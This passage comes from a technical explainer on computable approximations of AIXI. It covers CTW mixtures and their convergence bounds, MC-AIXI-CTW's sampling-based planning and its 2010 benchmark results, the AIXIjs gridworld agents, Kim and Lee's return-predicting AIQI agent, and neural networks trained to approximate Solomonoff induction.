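With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees. One ignores the past, the other looks at the latest bit, and each starts with half the weight. Suppose the history starts with a 0, followed by the ten bits 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Then another 0 arrives and breaks the pattern:

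| | Tree that ignores the past | Tree that looks at the latest bit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the ten alternating bits | 0.00024 | 0.061 |
| Share of the weight after them | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Probability given to the extra 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Share of the weight after the extra 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The break costs the better tree some of its lead, and the worse tree was still there to gain from it.

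### What remains of the convergence guarantee

Veness and colleagues prove a bound for any mixture of this kind. If μ is the true environment, the expected squared prediction errors over *n* cycles add up to at most

$$\min_{\rho}\;\big\{-\ln w_\rho + D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\big\}$$

Here *w*<sub>ρ</sub> is the prior weight of hypothesis ρ, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse, on average, ρ predicts the data than μ does. A bad result therefore means that no hypothesis in the class both predicts well and is reasonably simple.

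For suffix trees, the bound is useful in environments where the next percept depends only on the last few cycles and the rule never changes. The total error then grows at most logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle tends to zero. If the next percept depends on older cycles or the rule changes, an agent using suffix trees faces the problems of misspecification, except that it never runs out of hypotheses. For Solomonoff's mixture, the total error stays finite in every computable environment.

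The paper also argues that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible if, in addition, no mistake is irreversible. By the paper's own account, this argument "isn't completely rigorous", because the theorem it relies on covers countable classes, but the leaves' probabilities can take uncountably many values.

### Planning by sampling

AIXI's action rule goes through every possible future. In the largest test, a version of Pacman, an action takes 2 bits and a percept takes 24, so there are up to 2<sup>104</sup> possible futures over four cycles. MC-AIXI-CTW instead simulates a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

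Each simulation starts from the present. At points that earlier simulations have reached, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}\;+\;C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward that followed action *a* in earlier simulations, scaled by the horizon *m* and the range of rewards from α to β. The second is a bonus for rarely tried actions, where *T* counts visits and *C* sets the size of the bonus. Each simulation draws percepts at random according to the mixture's probabilities. When it reaches a new point, it continues with random actions up to the horizon, and the total reward is used to update the averages along its path. With enough simulations, the averages converge on the values the full calculation would give.

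During a simulation, the agent updates its context trees on the simulated percepts as if they were real, which shifts the weights of the hypotheses. Its plans can therefore take into account what it would learn, as AIXI's plans do. The agent reverses the updates before the next simulation.

This covers only discoveries that pay off within the horizon, which was between 2 and 12 cycles in the experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore added random exploration. In tic-tac-toe, the probability of a random action started at 99.99 per cent and fell by a millionth of its value each cycle.

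### Results from 2010

The table gives the agent's scores on eight of the nine test problems, after it learned with exploration and then played 5,000 cycles without it. The last column gives the scores when a simpler planner replaces the tree search. This planner tries each first action many times and chooses the later actions at random.

| Task | Cycles of learning | Search time per cycle | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
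|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the goal in a row of four cells that look the same | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Find cheese in a maze with look-alike cells | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger: listen, then open the door without the tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger: listen while seated, then stand up and open | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Reach the corner of a 4 × 4 grid without useful observations | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
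| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random unless it has just won with rock, in which case it plays rock again. If the agent plays scissors against the random moves, it breaks even on average, but it loses to rock a third of the time and can then win the next round with paper. These certain wins make up one round in four, so the best possible average is 0.25. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against the agent's opponent is 1/18, which rounds to the 0.06 in the table.

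MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where the paper compares them. Active-LZ, which predicts with a method from data compression, learned much more slowly. It has no result for tic-tac-toe because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree sorts histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test finds a difference in expected reward. These tests took so long that U-Tree could complete only 50,000 cycles per problem in two days.

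U-Tree commits to one set of states, and Veness and colleagues note that it can settle early on a poor set and never recover. CTW keeps every alternative tree in the average, so it can still shift weight to a better one later.

In the Pacman test, the agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze that it can't see as a whole. It senses nearby walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, and the smell of food a few steps away. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. According to the paper, it had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but the paper lists no reward for catching one, so the benefit may have been small. The agent also behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. The reason may be its 96-bit context, which covers fewer than four 26-bit cycles, because four cycles in an empty corridor can all look alike.

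Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect this agent to cope with real images or sound, because it would need trees so large that learning them would take a prohibitive amount of experience.

### AIXIjs and its list of gridworlds

Some working agents do eliminate wrong hypotheses. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents agents that run in a web browser and hold a finite list of hypotheses, with a stored weight for each. In the main experiments, the agent explores a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile has a dispenser that gives a reward with 75 per cent probability, and each hypothesis places the dispenser on a different tile.

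Under Bayes' rule, if the agent visits a tile and gets no reward, the hypothesis that puts the dispenser there keeps a quarter of its weight, relative to the others. If the agent gets a reward, every hypothesis that puts the dispenser on another tile gave that reward a probability of zero, so all their weights fall to zero at once.

This is safe because the experiment's designer put the true gridworld on the list, and no percept can contradict it. If someone moved the dispenser after the first reward, the next reward would contradict the only hypothesis left, and the agent would have no hypothesis to predict with.

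A stored weight can also reach zero through rounding. If 60 tiles are possible and the program multiplies the weights directly, then after about 535 unrewarded visits to one tile, its weight falls below the smallest number standard floating-point arithmetic can store. The true tile is almost certain to give a reward long before that.

AIXIjs also includes a minimum description length (MDL) agent, which acts on one simple hypothesis at a time. It treats tiles near the start as simpler and checks them first. This works well in a deterministic gridworld, where one visit that finds nothing rules a tile out. When the dispenser was in one of the simplest places, the MDL agent did better than a mixture agent that gave every tile the same weight.

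Aslanides reports that the MDL agent fails when the hypotheses are stochastic. It probably stays on the first tile because it waits for a contradiction, and no number of empty visits strictly rules out a dispenser that gives reward 75 per cent of the time. The mixture agent moves on once the hypothesis that the dispenser is on that tile has a low enough weight.

### Other contexts and added models

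Veness and colleagues propose replacing the latest bits in a suffix tree's context with a list of true-or-false questions about the history, which could include logical formulas. A tree might then branch on whether the agent has seen food in the last hundred cycles, which a context of 96 bits can't show. They state that the CTW recursion still works, so the agent still averages over all trees and eliminates none. What the agent can learn now depends on the questions the designer chose, and the class of hypotheses is still far from universal.

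They also point out that a weighted average of two mixtures is itself a mixture over both classes:

$$\xi\;:=\;\alpha\,\xi_1+(1-\alpha)\,\xi_2$$

An agent could use the same formula to add a model during a run, for example by giving the new model 1 per cent of the weight and leaving 99 per cent to the old mixture. If the new model predicts better, its weight overtakes the old mixture's once its log-loss since being added is about 6.6 bits lower. If the new model is useless, it adds at most 0.015 bits to the agent's log-loss over its whole future. When an agent scores hypotheses by probability, a wrong one with a small weight does little harm to its predictions, so there is little need to remove it. The wrong hypothesis still takes computing time, and the earlier example with left and right shows that it can affect actions if it predicts very large rewards.

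### Predicting returns instead of percepts

AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), predicts its own return instead of forming hypotheses about the environment. The return is the sum of its next *H* rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In each cycle, AIQI predicts the return for every possible action without simulating the future, then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it sometimes acts at random.

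A hypothesis in AIQI gives probabilities for the return, and Bayes' rule scores it by the probability it gave to the return that followed. AIXI would eliminate a program that got one pixel of a camera image wrong, but a hypothesis in AIQI doesn't have to predict the image at all. It loses no weight as long as it gets the returns right.

The agent can score a predicted return only *H* cycles later, when it learns the actual return. AIQI therefore keeps *N* separate mixtures, with *N* at least as large as *H*, and uses them in turn. By the time it uses a mixture again, it knows the return that mixture last predicted.

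Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible in every environment in a class. They cite a proof that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this for ε below ¼. The difference comes from AIQI's random exploration. The guarantee has the weakness described earlier, that an agent caught in a trap counts as acting optimally from then on.

The proof assumes that AIQI's class contains the true distribution of returns. That distribution depends on how AIQI acts, which in turn depends on its predictions, so the assumption is circular. A reflective oracle can satisfy it, but no real computer can run one exactly. The settings are also demanding. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem requires a horizon of 917 cycles, 10,000 possible levels of return and 1,307 separate mixtures.

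AIQI also loses AIXI's ability to learn from another agent's behaviour. In Kim and Lee's example, each episode lasts *H* actions. The reward is 1 if all of them are action 1, 0 if the first is action 1 but a later one is not, and, say, 0.3 if the first is anything else. Suppose the observed agent usually gives up partway, so that only 15 per cent of the episodes it starts with action 1 succeed. AIQI correctly learns that starting with action 1 brought an average of 0.15, so it avoids action 1 and never learns that persisting would earn 1. Its hypotheses are right about the other agent's returns, but those are the wrong quantity for choosing its own actions. AIXI's hypotheses describe the environment, so it can learn to act optimally from such a history if any policy can.

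Kim and Lee built AIQI-CTW for their experiments. It predicts returns with context trees, so it uses KT estimates and no hypothesis's weight ever falls to zero. On rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, it earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time, because it doesn't have to search.

The comparison is about speed. MC-AIXI-CTW ran for only 10,000 cycles, with 40 simulations per action in the grid, although in 2010 it had needed 25,000 cycles and 500 simulations per action to score near the optimum in that environment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation. Their own agent used between 2 and 12 mixtures and at most 13 levels of return, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

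### Neural networks trained on many programs

Another approach trains a neural network instead of storing hypotheses. The network learns to predict the output of programs that are drawn at random, with short ones more likely, and run for a limited time. Genewein and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jordi Grau-Moya and others for the claim that this kind of training could, in principle, reach the universal mixture.

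This happens because training minimises log-loss, and the mixture has the lowest average log-loss on data drawn in this way. Suppose the four programs from the earlier example have prior weights of 8, 2, 2 and 1, as before, and the actions are again 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. On average, three of every 13 training sequences begin with the percepts 1, 0, 1, 0. Two come from "repeat" and one from "switch", and the two from "repeat" continue with 1. The network therefore minimises its loss by giving 1 a probability of 2/3, as the mixture does.

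The network doesn't test whether each program's output exactly matches the history. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes this training as building an adaptive inference procedure into the network's ordinary computation. If the network learned the right proportions exactly, programs that fail the test would have no influence on its predictions, because they never produced a training sequence that begins with this history. In practice it only approximates those proportions, so a contradicted program may still shift its predictions slightly.

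Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to large language models. They suggest that training on internet text can be seen as the same kind of approximation, limited by computing power and improving as the models grow. They call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and note that current models are weak at continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. A predictor also needs a way to choose actions before it becomes an agent, and they consider it an open question how closely current systems approximate AIXI's form of planning.

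The network is not universal, because it learns only from programs that produce their output in limited time. It also lacks the exact predictor's guarantee for individual environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* examines how much of the classical theory, which concerns the exact predictor, holds for a network that comes close to it. Low average loss does not settle this, because a particular 40-bit program comes up only about once in a trillion training sequences. A network could predict that program's output badly forever with almost no effect on the average, whereas the exact predictor would make at most 40 outright mistakes on it.
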